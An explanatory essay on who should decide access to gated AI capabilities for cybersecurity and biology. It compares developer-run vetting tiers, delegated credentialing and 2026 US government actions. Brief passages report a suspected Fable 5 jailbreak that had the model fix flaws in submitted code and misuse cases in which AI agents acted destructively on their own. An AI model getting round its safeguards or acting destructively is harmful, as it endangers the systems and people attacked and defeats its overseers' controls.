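# Who decides who may use dangerous AI capabilities: developers, governments or independent bodies

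## What is being gated, and the decisions involved

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and some can help with biology that might produce a dangerous organism. Developers of the most capable of these models, including the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI, release a restricted version to the general public and a less restricted one to vetted people and organisations. A gated capability is one that a developer blocks for ordinary users and opens to approved ones. People disagree about whether the developer, a government, or an independent body such as a professional association or credentialing service should approve users.

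The question became practical in 2026. From April, developers chose who could use their models. Anthropic, for example, gave selected companies access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). From June, the US government intervened, first with Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and then with an export-control directive. The directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI.

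### Why defenders and attackers want the same thing

When a software maker announces a flaw, it usually publishes a fix as well, which some users install within a day and others only after months. Anyone who can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine, can break into the systems of users who haven't yet updated. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's own finding that Mythos Preview can write an exploit in hours instead of weeks. The company tested the model on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

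A defender wants that exploit too, because running it against her own company's machines shows her whether the flaw is reachable there and whether the fix closes it. Her program and the attacker's may be identical. They differ in who owns the target and whether the owner agreed to the test. A user can claim anything about both in a request, and the model has little means of checking, which is the basic reason for vetting people as well as filtering requests.

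The same is true of flaws that nobody has announced. According to Nolan, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of them within a few weeks, the oldest a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company acknowledged that attackers could also use this ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic attributes this to the model's skill at coding and reasoning, which is what ordinary customers pay for.

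In biology, the Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, points to work at Stanford University in which researchers used AI-assisted design to engineer phages, viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Phages might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But some of the skill needed to design a virus against a chosen host might carry over to viruses that infect humans, though how much is uncertain. Getting from a model's answer to actual harm also takes more steps than in software, since somebody has to build the organism in a laboratory. But nobody can issue an overnight fix for a pathogen that is already spreading.

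Abilities like these are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for a developer that can only treat all users alike. The developer can release the model and accept the misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits. Access control can avoid this dilemma by making permission depend on who the user is.

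Ideally, according to that paper, a developer would train a separate model for each class of user, with hazardous knowledge present in some and absent from others. This is expensive, so the paper tests a cheaper method, GRAM, which isolates hazardous knowledge within a single model. One experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four separable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a harmless stand-in, the programming language Lisp. The largest models in the study had 5 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

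Instead, developers mostly keep one model and vary the safeguards around it. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, GPT-6 Sol runs with standard safeguards for the public and with fewer refusals for approved users, while a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Anthropic's first public model of the Mythos class, Fable 5, passed some cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Approved users could have the less restricted Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the filter was deliberately conservative and would catch some legitimate security work. People doing that work therefore have a reason to seek approval.

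An access tier is a level of permission that determines which models an approved user may run and which safeguards the developer relaxes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its current vetting scheme for security work, bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and approval does not relax the safeguards on biology. Anyone may use the public models to review code or patch known flaws.

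### Six decisions

RUSI asks who sets the tiers in these schemes, on what published criteria, "and with what recourse" for those denied access. A fuller list has six decisions. A developer usually makes all six, but each could be assigned to a different body.

| Decision | Who makes it in developers' programmes today | Who else could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Which capability to gate | The developer | A security agency that sets a threshold of hacking ability |
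| What the eligibility criteria are | The developer | A public standards agency |
| Whether an applicant meets them | The developer, together with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | A professional body that examines security testers |
| Whom to watch after approval, and how | The developer, from stored records of use | An outside auditor, from logs that the user keeps |
| When to revoke access | The developer | The body that granted the approval |
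| How to settle an appeal | The developer, where an appeal exists | A panel or ombudsman with no part in the first decision |

Under private gatekeeping, the developer sets the eligibility criteria and decides each application itself. Under delegated vetting, a government, professional body or credentialing service decides who is eligible and the developer relies on that decision. A developer can also combine the two by handing over some of the decisions in the table and keeping others. Anthropic's programme is close to private gatekeeping. The company decides, but it accepts as evidence the accreditations of outside bodies such as CREST, which assesses security-testing firms.

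The third decision involves both verifying applicants' identities and judging whether they should have access. An identity check alone is not enough, since a criminal can hold a valid passport. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and the company later added tiers for people willing to show that they work as defenders.

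Even a single decision can be split between different bodies. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability and so become "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists published a memo objecting that the NSA also helps to set that threshold, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The memo proposes a system like FedRAMP, the US scheme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors test a service against federal standards and government officials then decide whether to accept the risk.

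Some of the six are harder to hand over than others. Anyone with the expertise can write criteria. Monitoring, on the other hand, depends on who holds the records of use. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, which Anthropic requires by default, and for that reason the company keeps most Bedrock customers out of its programme. And whoever makes the decisions, the developer still has to carry them out, because the model runs on computers under its control or its cloud partners'. (An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has no such control point, and none of the six decisions can bind its users.)

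Whoever does the vetting can wrongly admit someone dangerous or wrongly refuse someone legitimate. With the same evidence about applicants, stricter criteria will generally produce fewer wrongful admissions but more wrongful refusals. Reducing both requires better evidence. Wrongful refusals are also harder to see, because an attack by an approved user has victims and may make the news, whereas the only effect of a wrongful refusal may be that a defender misses a flaw they would otherwise have found.

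### One applicant under two arrangements

Joan Pruitt is a hypothetical penetration tester at a six-person firm in Arizona. Clients pay her to break into their systems, with written permission, and report how she did it. The firm is three years old and has no accreditation, though two of its testers hold the OSCP, a certificate in offensive security. Pruitt suspects a flaw in a hospital's billing system and wants an AI model to write an exploit to prove it.

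Start with private gatekeeping, using Anthropic's rules as of late 2026. The public model blocks her request, because Anthropic has placed exploit development in the second of its three tiers, Red Team Access. Only organisations can apply for that tier, so Pruitt needs her firm behind her. Anthropic has written the criteria in some detail. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation, or with a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has neither must supply all of the following:

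- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months

The firm must also attest to security controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices. Pruitt's firm can probably meet these requirements, but doing so does not guarantee approval. Anthropic's published policy also lists broader grounds on which it may withhold access, such as the risk that someone could compel a user to hand it over. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so Pruitt would find it harder to get approval if her clients were police forces instead of hospitals.

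Anthropic's reviewers then decide. They aim to do so within two weeks, but high demand has made them slower. The first approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, which is of little use to a penetration tester, so the firm must apply again to serve clients. With the second approval, the firm may give the hospital a finished report that its own staff have reviewed, but never the model's raw output.

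Once a firm has access, Anthropic by default stores records of its use and monitors them for misuse. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A firm whose application is rejected can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Holders of banned accounts can submit an appeal form to Anthropic's Safeguards team, but neither process provides for review outside the company.

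If Pruitt also wants OpenAI's specialised cyber models, her firm must apply separately, with a different form and different rules. Under its terms, OpenAI can likewise suspend or end access at its sole discretion. According to OpenAI's help pages, its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

Now suppose the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the criteria and a professional body applies them. Anthropic can still make the first decision, which capabilities to gate, and delegate only the decision about who gets access. Pruitt's firm sends its evidence to the professional body once and receives a credential, a reusable proof of eligibility that several developers can accept. The firm shows the credential to Anthropic and then to OpenAI, and neither repeats the review.

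Whether she fares better depends on what NIST writes. The Federation's memo offers draft criteria for a narrower group, the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered frontier models under the executive order. Partners would have to contribute significantly to a critical infrastructure sector, have enough security to protect the model, and log usage. They could not be selected on the basis of a commercial relationship with the developer, which would help a small firm with no contacts at Anthropic. But the contribution requirement might exclude her firm, since one hospital client is weak evidence of a significant contribution. Anthropic's list has no such requirement.

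The developer and the professional body share the job of monitoring Pruitt. The developer can see what she asks the model to do, while the body sees the firm's logs when it re-examines her credential, perhaps once a year. Unless the developer passes on its warnings, the body, which has the power to cancel the credential, may be the last to learn of a problem. Cancellation is also a heavier sanction than losing one account, because it can shut her out of every developer's programme at once. That is welcome if she has turned to crime, but if the body has made a mistake, she can't go to another developer, as she could under private gatekeeping. The developers would presumably keep the power to suspend her access in an emergency.

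Her appeal could go to a panel that took no part in the first decision, but only if someone sets one up. Moving a decision to a public authority does not by itself create such a panel. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and Biometric Update notes that it spells out no public appeal process. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, asks universities to publish who decides on access requests, what evidence that person needs, how long an answer should take and where applicants can appeal. Pruitt's firm would need the same information from a credentialing body before paying for the certificates and security controls that an application requires.

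## The case for letting developers decide

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no US law specified who could use such a model, and no agency had the job of choosing. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone or kept it to itself, but it gave access to about 50 organisations. Developers made the first choices largely because nobody else was ready to. The case for letting them continue is that they know the model better than any outsider, can see how people use it, and can change the rules or close an account without asking anyone.

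### What a developer knows and can do

A developer can test its models before anyone else. Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws before it announced the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic learned from results like these which abilities to restrict. An outside body would have had to repeat the tests or wait for the company to share its findings.

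But while Anthropic's engineers can estimate how much damage an exploit-writing tool could do, their tests can't show whether a particular security firm is honest. Test results are also easy to share, and Anthropic was already discussing the model's abilities with US officials when it announced the model. The developer's expertise is therefore a better reason to let it decide which capabilities to restrict than to let it decide who may use them.

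A stronger argument for letting developers decide is that they can monitor how their models are used. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months, from fraud to cyberattacks in which AI agents acted destructively on their own. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. An outside body could have vetted such a customer perfectly and still missed the attack, because the customer had done nothing wrong. Anthropic argues that these thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and the developer is usually best placed to do so.

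However, Anthropic lets organisations exempt from its data retention rules use gated models internally without keeping records of their use. Its planned safeguards for businesses, developed with more than 100 customers, will store the records in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. If Anthropic can still detect misuse under that arrangement, the monitor does not need to own the records, and an outside auditor could in principle examine them too.

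Developers can also change their rules quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic's verification programme for security work had one level of access and aimed to decide on applications within two business days, according to its help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. By October it had three tiers and a target of seven business days. By early December the company aimed to answer applicants for the lowest tier in two days and those for the middle tier in two weeks. A government agency that had to consult the public before each change would have struggled to make changes this quickly.

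Changing a filter takes longer than changing the written rules it learns from. Anthropic released its public model Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology, then spent several weeks narrowing it. As the company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, its staff rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Only the developer could have retrained the filter, although an outside body could have commented on the rules.

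Developers can cut off a user even faster. In Anthropic's two upper tiers, an organisation that exceeds its permitted number of users in the developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. An outside body could order a developer to suspend someone, but an intruder could keep working until the order arrived. This is a good reason to let developers suspend accounts in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to let them judge applications, most of which can wait a few days.

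Finally, a developer can let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic argues, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), that the greatest risk comes from users who can direct a model themselves, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code. The tool returns a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and of the model's confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Customers can't ask it for an exploit. As such tools become more useful, fewer people need direct access and the vetting that comes with it.

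### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first participants in Project Glasswing itself. On 7 April 2026 it named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and run penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement gave no criteria by which other uninvited organisations could qualify.

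Anthropic began this way to give defenders a head start. It expected other companies to build similar models soon. In June it predicted that many would have them within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. If defenders have only a few months, it makes sense to begin with the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, and a company can draw up a list of those faster than it can design an application process.

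On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The new members were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had largely lacked. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that a successful attack on the code of all the new members could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

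Between April and July, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Anthropic believes the true impact was at least five times higher, because the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners. This is good evidence that a developer can quickly put a dangerous model to defensive use by choosing well-known organisations. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic chose the best ones, since nobody knows what the organisations it left out would have found. Finding flaws is also only part of the work, and by June the company was describing checking, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck.

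Hand-picking also doesn't scale. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, but Glasswing had only 200 members.

Anthropic also soon lost sole control of the list. After the export-control directive in June, it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only once the government approved this on 26 June, as the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5*. It then had to coordinate with the government over access for the remaining partners in the US and abroad.

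### From a list to an application form

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program that security teams could apply to, but it covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic combined the two on 6 October, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants can now seek one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
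|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence, besides identity | A description of the applicant's security work | Proof of testing experience, such as an accreditation or a redacted report | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
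| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A bank, for example, might have a red team, a group of employees who attack its systems to find weaknesses. An administrator applies to Anthropic through an online portal, giving the bank's legal name, address and registration number. The bank must show that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate. It must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of skill, such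 as the testers' certificates or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

If the bank qualifies only for Defense Access at first, it gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. After approval, the administrator has to assign the new permissions to a particular workspace or role before anyone can use them, and may give Red Team Access only to members of the team named in the application. Anthropic monitors the bank and can withdraw its access on the same terms as for Pruitt's firm.

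An open application process lets in organisations that Anthropic would never have thought to invite. Applicants also learn what evidence to collect, and those who fail get a decision they can respond to. Organisations missing from the original Glasswing list had received no decision. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that ArmorCode, a security firm that uses the models in its research and engineering teams, got in through the earlier version of the programme.

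The disadvantage is that Anthropic has to judge many applicants it knows little about, so it will make more mistakes. In July the company said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Anthropic publishes its target waiting times, but not how many people have applied, how many it has approved or how long they waited, so outsiders can't work out the refusal rate, let alone the share of refusals that were wrong.

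Anthropic also carried the old list over into the new system. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without having to seek approval again for current models. Newcomers to that tier face an in-depth review by Anthropic and the US government. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified public-sector security teams could also use Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's GovCloud service.

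OpenAI's programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak Access, began with identity checks that many people could attempt and became more selective as it added tiers. Anthropic, by contrast, first gave its strongest model to a few famous organisations and then widened access. Both companies now ask for more evidence as the risk rises.

### Biology

Anthropic runs a separate scheme for biologists because approval for security work does not lift its biology safeguards. *Expanding support for scientists* reports that by late August 2026 the company was setting up the scheme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September, and researchers can now apply through it to use advanced capabilities on *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

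Under the programme, Anthropic approves standard use for a year and high-risk use for six months. A high-risk approval covers a single project, so a laboratory has to apply again for a second high-risk project. In the cyber programme, a tier instead covers a range of work by the same team. Approving each project gives the reviewer more information, which matters because a respected laboratory can still propose a dangerous experiment. It also means more paperwork, and a six-month approval may run out before a long study is finished.

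*Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes OpenAI's scheme for biology, which offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after the company reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Only institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI are eligible, so a university laboratory without one is excluded before anyone considers how safely it works.

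### Checking identity is different from deciding eligibility

If a developer answered its critics by hiring an outside firm to check passports, the arrangement would still be private gatekeeping, not delegated vetting. It would help somewhat, since the firm might be better at spotting forgeries and the developer would handle fewer sensitive documents.

Suppose an independent researcher applies for Defense Access. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. If a contractor compares the two and reports that they match, Anthropic knows the applicant's name, but it still has to decide whether the work she describes is real security work and whether the tier she wants is suitable. The contractor doesn't assess either question and can't overrule a rejection. Anthropic also wrote the criteria and can change them without consulting the contractor.

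Anthropic delegates a little more when it relies on professional bodies. A penetration-testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with an accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or authority to assign official identifiers to newly found flaws. Other organisations award these credentials, and they examine competence as well as identity. But Anthropic can still reject a firm that has them, whereas under delegated vetting it would have to accept the outside body's decision even when its own reviewers disagreed.

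Specialized Access is harder to classify, because the US government takes part in the review. Anthropic doesn't say who decides if it and the government disagree. If the government can veto an applicant but can't require Anthropic to accept one, an applicant needs approval from both.

### The gatekeeper is also the seller

The main objection to private gatekeeping is that the developer earns money from the people it approves. Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. A large company that plans to run the model over all its code would bring in more revenue than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, although a flaw in the volunteer's program might endanger more people. A developer that has to choose between them has a financial reason to prefer the company,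 whatever its written criteria are.

Developers can reply that restricting access costs them money. Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April, though it could have. It gave the first partners credits, and in July it described its verification programme as free, though applicants now need a paid plan or a linked account with a cloud provider. It has also spent money on the volunteers whom a profit-seeking gatekeeper might neglect, donating $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announcing a further $35 million in credits for open-source security in August. A developer would also suffer, in reputation and probably in court, if a customer it had approved carried out a serious attack.

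These replies are fairly convincing on the worry that a developer will approve anyone who pays, but less so on favouritism, because a developer can be strict with strangers and still be generous to its business partners. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners of Glasswing, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds. They were reasonable choices, since so much of the world's software runs on their systems, but an outsider can't tell how much the commercial relationship mattered, if at all.

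Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets. Its own scanner, Claude Security, began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August. Anthropic was then working with selected partners to build the model into their products, and other firms could register their interest. In early October it was still not reviewing applications for customer-facing products such as scanners, and it opened applications for some defensive products only later in the autumn. Anthropic had a safety reason for this order, because it could control what its own tool did with the model, but the order also gave it a head start over rivals (a later section considers how vetting affects competition). Both explanations fit the facts, and Anthropic alone judged how long the delay needed to be.

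Anthropic seems to accept that its role should not be permanent. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that within a few years an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects like it. It did not say whether such a body should also decide who gets access to its models.

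## The case for letting governments decide

A government earns nothing from the users it approves, so it avoids the conflict of interest that weakens the case for letting developers decide. It also answers to the people who would suffer from a mistake. Most of the people an attack on a Glasswing partner could harm are not Anthropic's customers and have no say in its criteria for access, but many of them can vote.

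### What a government adds

Elected officials and the people they appoint have to defend their decisions in public. In July 2026, for example, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, took questions from a House committee about the department's restrictions on two Anthropic models (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic's reviewers do not have to answer questions at a hearing like this when they refuse a hospital's request for access.

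Governments also have secret intelligence that companies lack. Suppose a security firm applies for access with a valid registration, certified testers and real clients, but a foreign intelligence service secretly controls it. Anthropic's reviewers, who rely on public registries and redacted reports, would probably approve it. A security agency might know who pays the firm's owners, but might be unable to tell Anthropic without exposing its source. This is a good argument for giving the agency a veto, but a weaker one for having it judge every applicant, since it will have no secret information about most of them.

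A government can also set one standard for every developer. If several companies sell similar models, an applicant whom a strict company refuses can try a more lenient one, and the strict company loses a customer. No developer can fix this alone, but a law could do so for the developers it covers, except in the case of open-weight models.

Finally, governments can punish misuse with prison, a stronger penalty than a developer's power to close an account. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecutors can bring these cases regardless of who approved the user, so the power to punish is only a modest reason for the government to do the vetting. That power is more useful when people apply for access, because lying to a federal agency is itself a crime.

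The same order shows how a government's priorities might differ from a seller's. It directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations may bring an AI company little revenue, but an attack on a rural hospital could close its emergency room.

### Executive Order 14409

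The US government moved towards this role in stages. In April 2026 the White House opposed expanding Project Glasswing. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements did not cover who could use the models. President Donald Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, the same day Anthropic expanded Glasswing.

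Under Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) lead the work of designing the classified test and setting the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to the threshold or to a finding about a particular model. On either reading, a security agency makes the final decision, and developers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

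A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does, though news reports often describe this as a review before public release. Section 3 gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming, and sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the release to the public.

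Developers can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for the selection and no way to settle disagreements. A developer could draw up a list and ask officials for comments, or officials could cross out names, and either would count as collaboration. The selection also covers only early access. After a model's general release, section 3 leaves the developer to decide who may use its gated capabilities.

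Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But that limit applies only to section 3, and a later section preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* finds the order more useful than its disclaimer suggests. If the government can measure when a model has become dangerous, it has the foundation a workable mandatory system would need. Such measurements help the government decide which capabilities to restrict, but they help much less in deciding who should have access to them.

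### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricting transfers of its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The restrictions applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night.

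Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. This essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

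The directive was a poor demonstration of the government's advantage in intelligence. Officials may have known more than they told Anthropic, but if they had evidence against particular users, they could have named those users. Instead, the directive excluded all foreigners.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, writing that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, his letter removed the licence requirement for listed entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department was now approving users by name. It kept the restrictions on Fable 5, even though Fable has more safeguards than Mythos. This makes some sense if the worry was a jailbreak,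 since the public could use Fable and only selected organisations could use Mythos.

The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts AI safety and governance worldwide.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group, saying it was doing so at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI itself described the users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That wording leaves unclear whether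 officials had to approve the list or could remove a name from it. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios.

### Gold Eagle and the dispute over "voluntary"

The executive order had also told the Treasury to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July. The administration launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. On 17 July CNBC reported that the government was now dictating who could use new models. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC relied on anonymous sources, and their account differs from the official one on each point below.

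| Question | Official position | CNBC's anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| What does the clearinghouse do? | It finds and checks software flaws and coordinates the patches (executive order) | It also puts the White House in charge of which companies can use new models |
| Who selects the early partners? | Developers and the government together (executive order) | The government, which must explicitly approve them |
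| Who controls a release? | Its timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (White House official) | The administration, by dictating who gets access |

The White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that any testing or meetings are voluntary. CNBC's claims about explicit approval and the clearinghouse each came from a single source. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, relies on CNBC's reporting and so does not independently confirm it.

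Both sides could be partly right. No published rule requires a developer to get its partners approved, so the official's description is legally accurate. But a developer that ignored a request in July would have known what had happened to Anthropic in June. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore calls the system "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, takes a similar view. It argues that the order in effect created involuntary licensing from the start, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

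The evidence of pressure over releases is strong, because Lutnick's directive and OpenAI's statement are both on the record. There is less evidence that officials approve partners one by one. The letter of 26 June shows they did so once, for one model, as a way out of a ban. CNBC's report suggests they meant to make it routine.

### The framework that nobody published

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework called for in section 3. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official confirmed this to Axios on the record but would not describe the contents or say who had seen them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires the benchmark to be classified but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

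Outsiders know the text only through leaks. According to Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. Axios's sources could not say who the trusted partners would be.

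If accurate, these leaks weaken two of the arguments for government vetting. A framework that leaves out open models and relies on developers to volunteer does not set one standard for everybody, and voters can hold a government responsible for its criteria only if they can read them. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the secrecy about both the criteria and the partners, and a left-right coalition has campaigned for publication. Secrecy about the benchmark is easier to defend than secrecy about what qualifies a trusted partner. A foreign agency could learn from the benchmark what US officials fear most, but it would seem to gain little from knowing that a partner must run a power station.

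The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that by September companies were eager to become trusted partners but did not know how. At the end of that month, Trump and six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to a four-point safety plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on 13 October.

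The clearest public evidence in November and December 2026 that the government helps choose users is that it takes part in Anthropic's reviews of newcomers to Specialized Access. Anthropic alone decides who gets access to the two lower tiers. The government's role is narrower than CNBC's sources predicted, although they were talking about models that the public could not yet use.

### Legal authority

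Export rules usually apply to goods and technologies on a published list. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" notice, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular transfers. Lutnick's letter was one of these. It cited an export regulation and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig know of no earlier case in which the US used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

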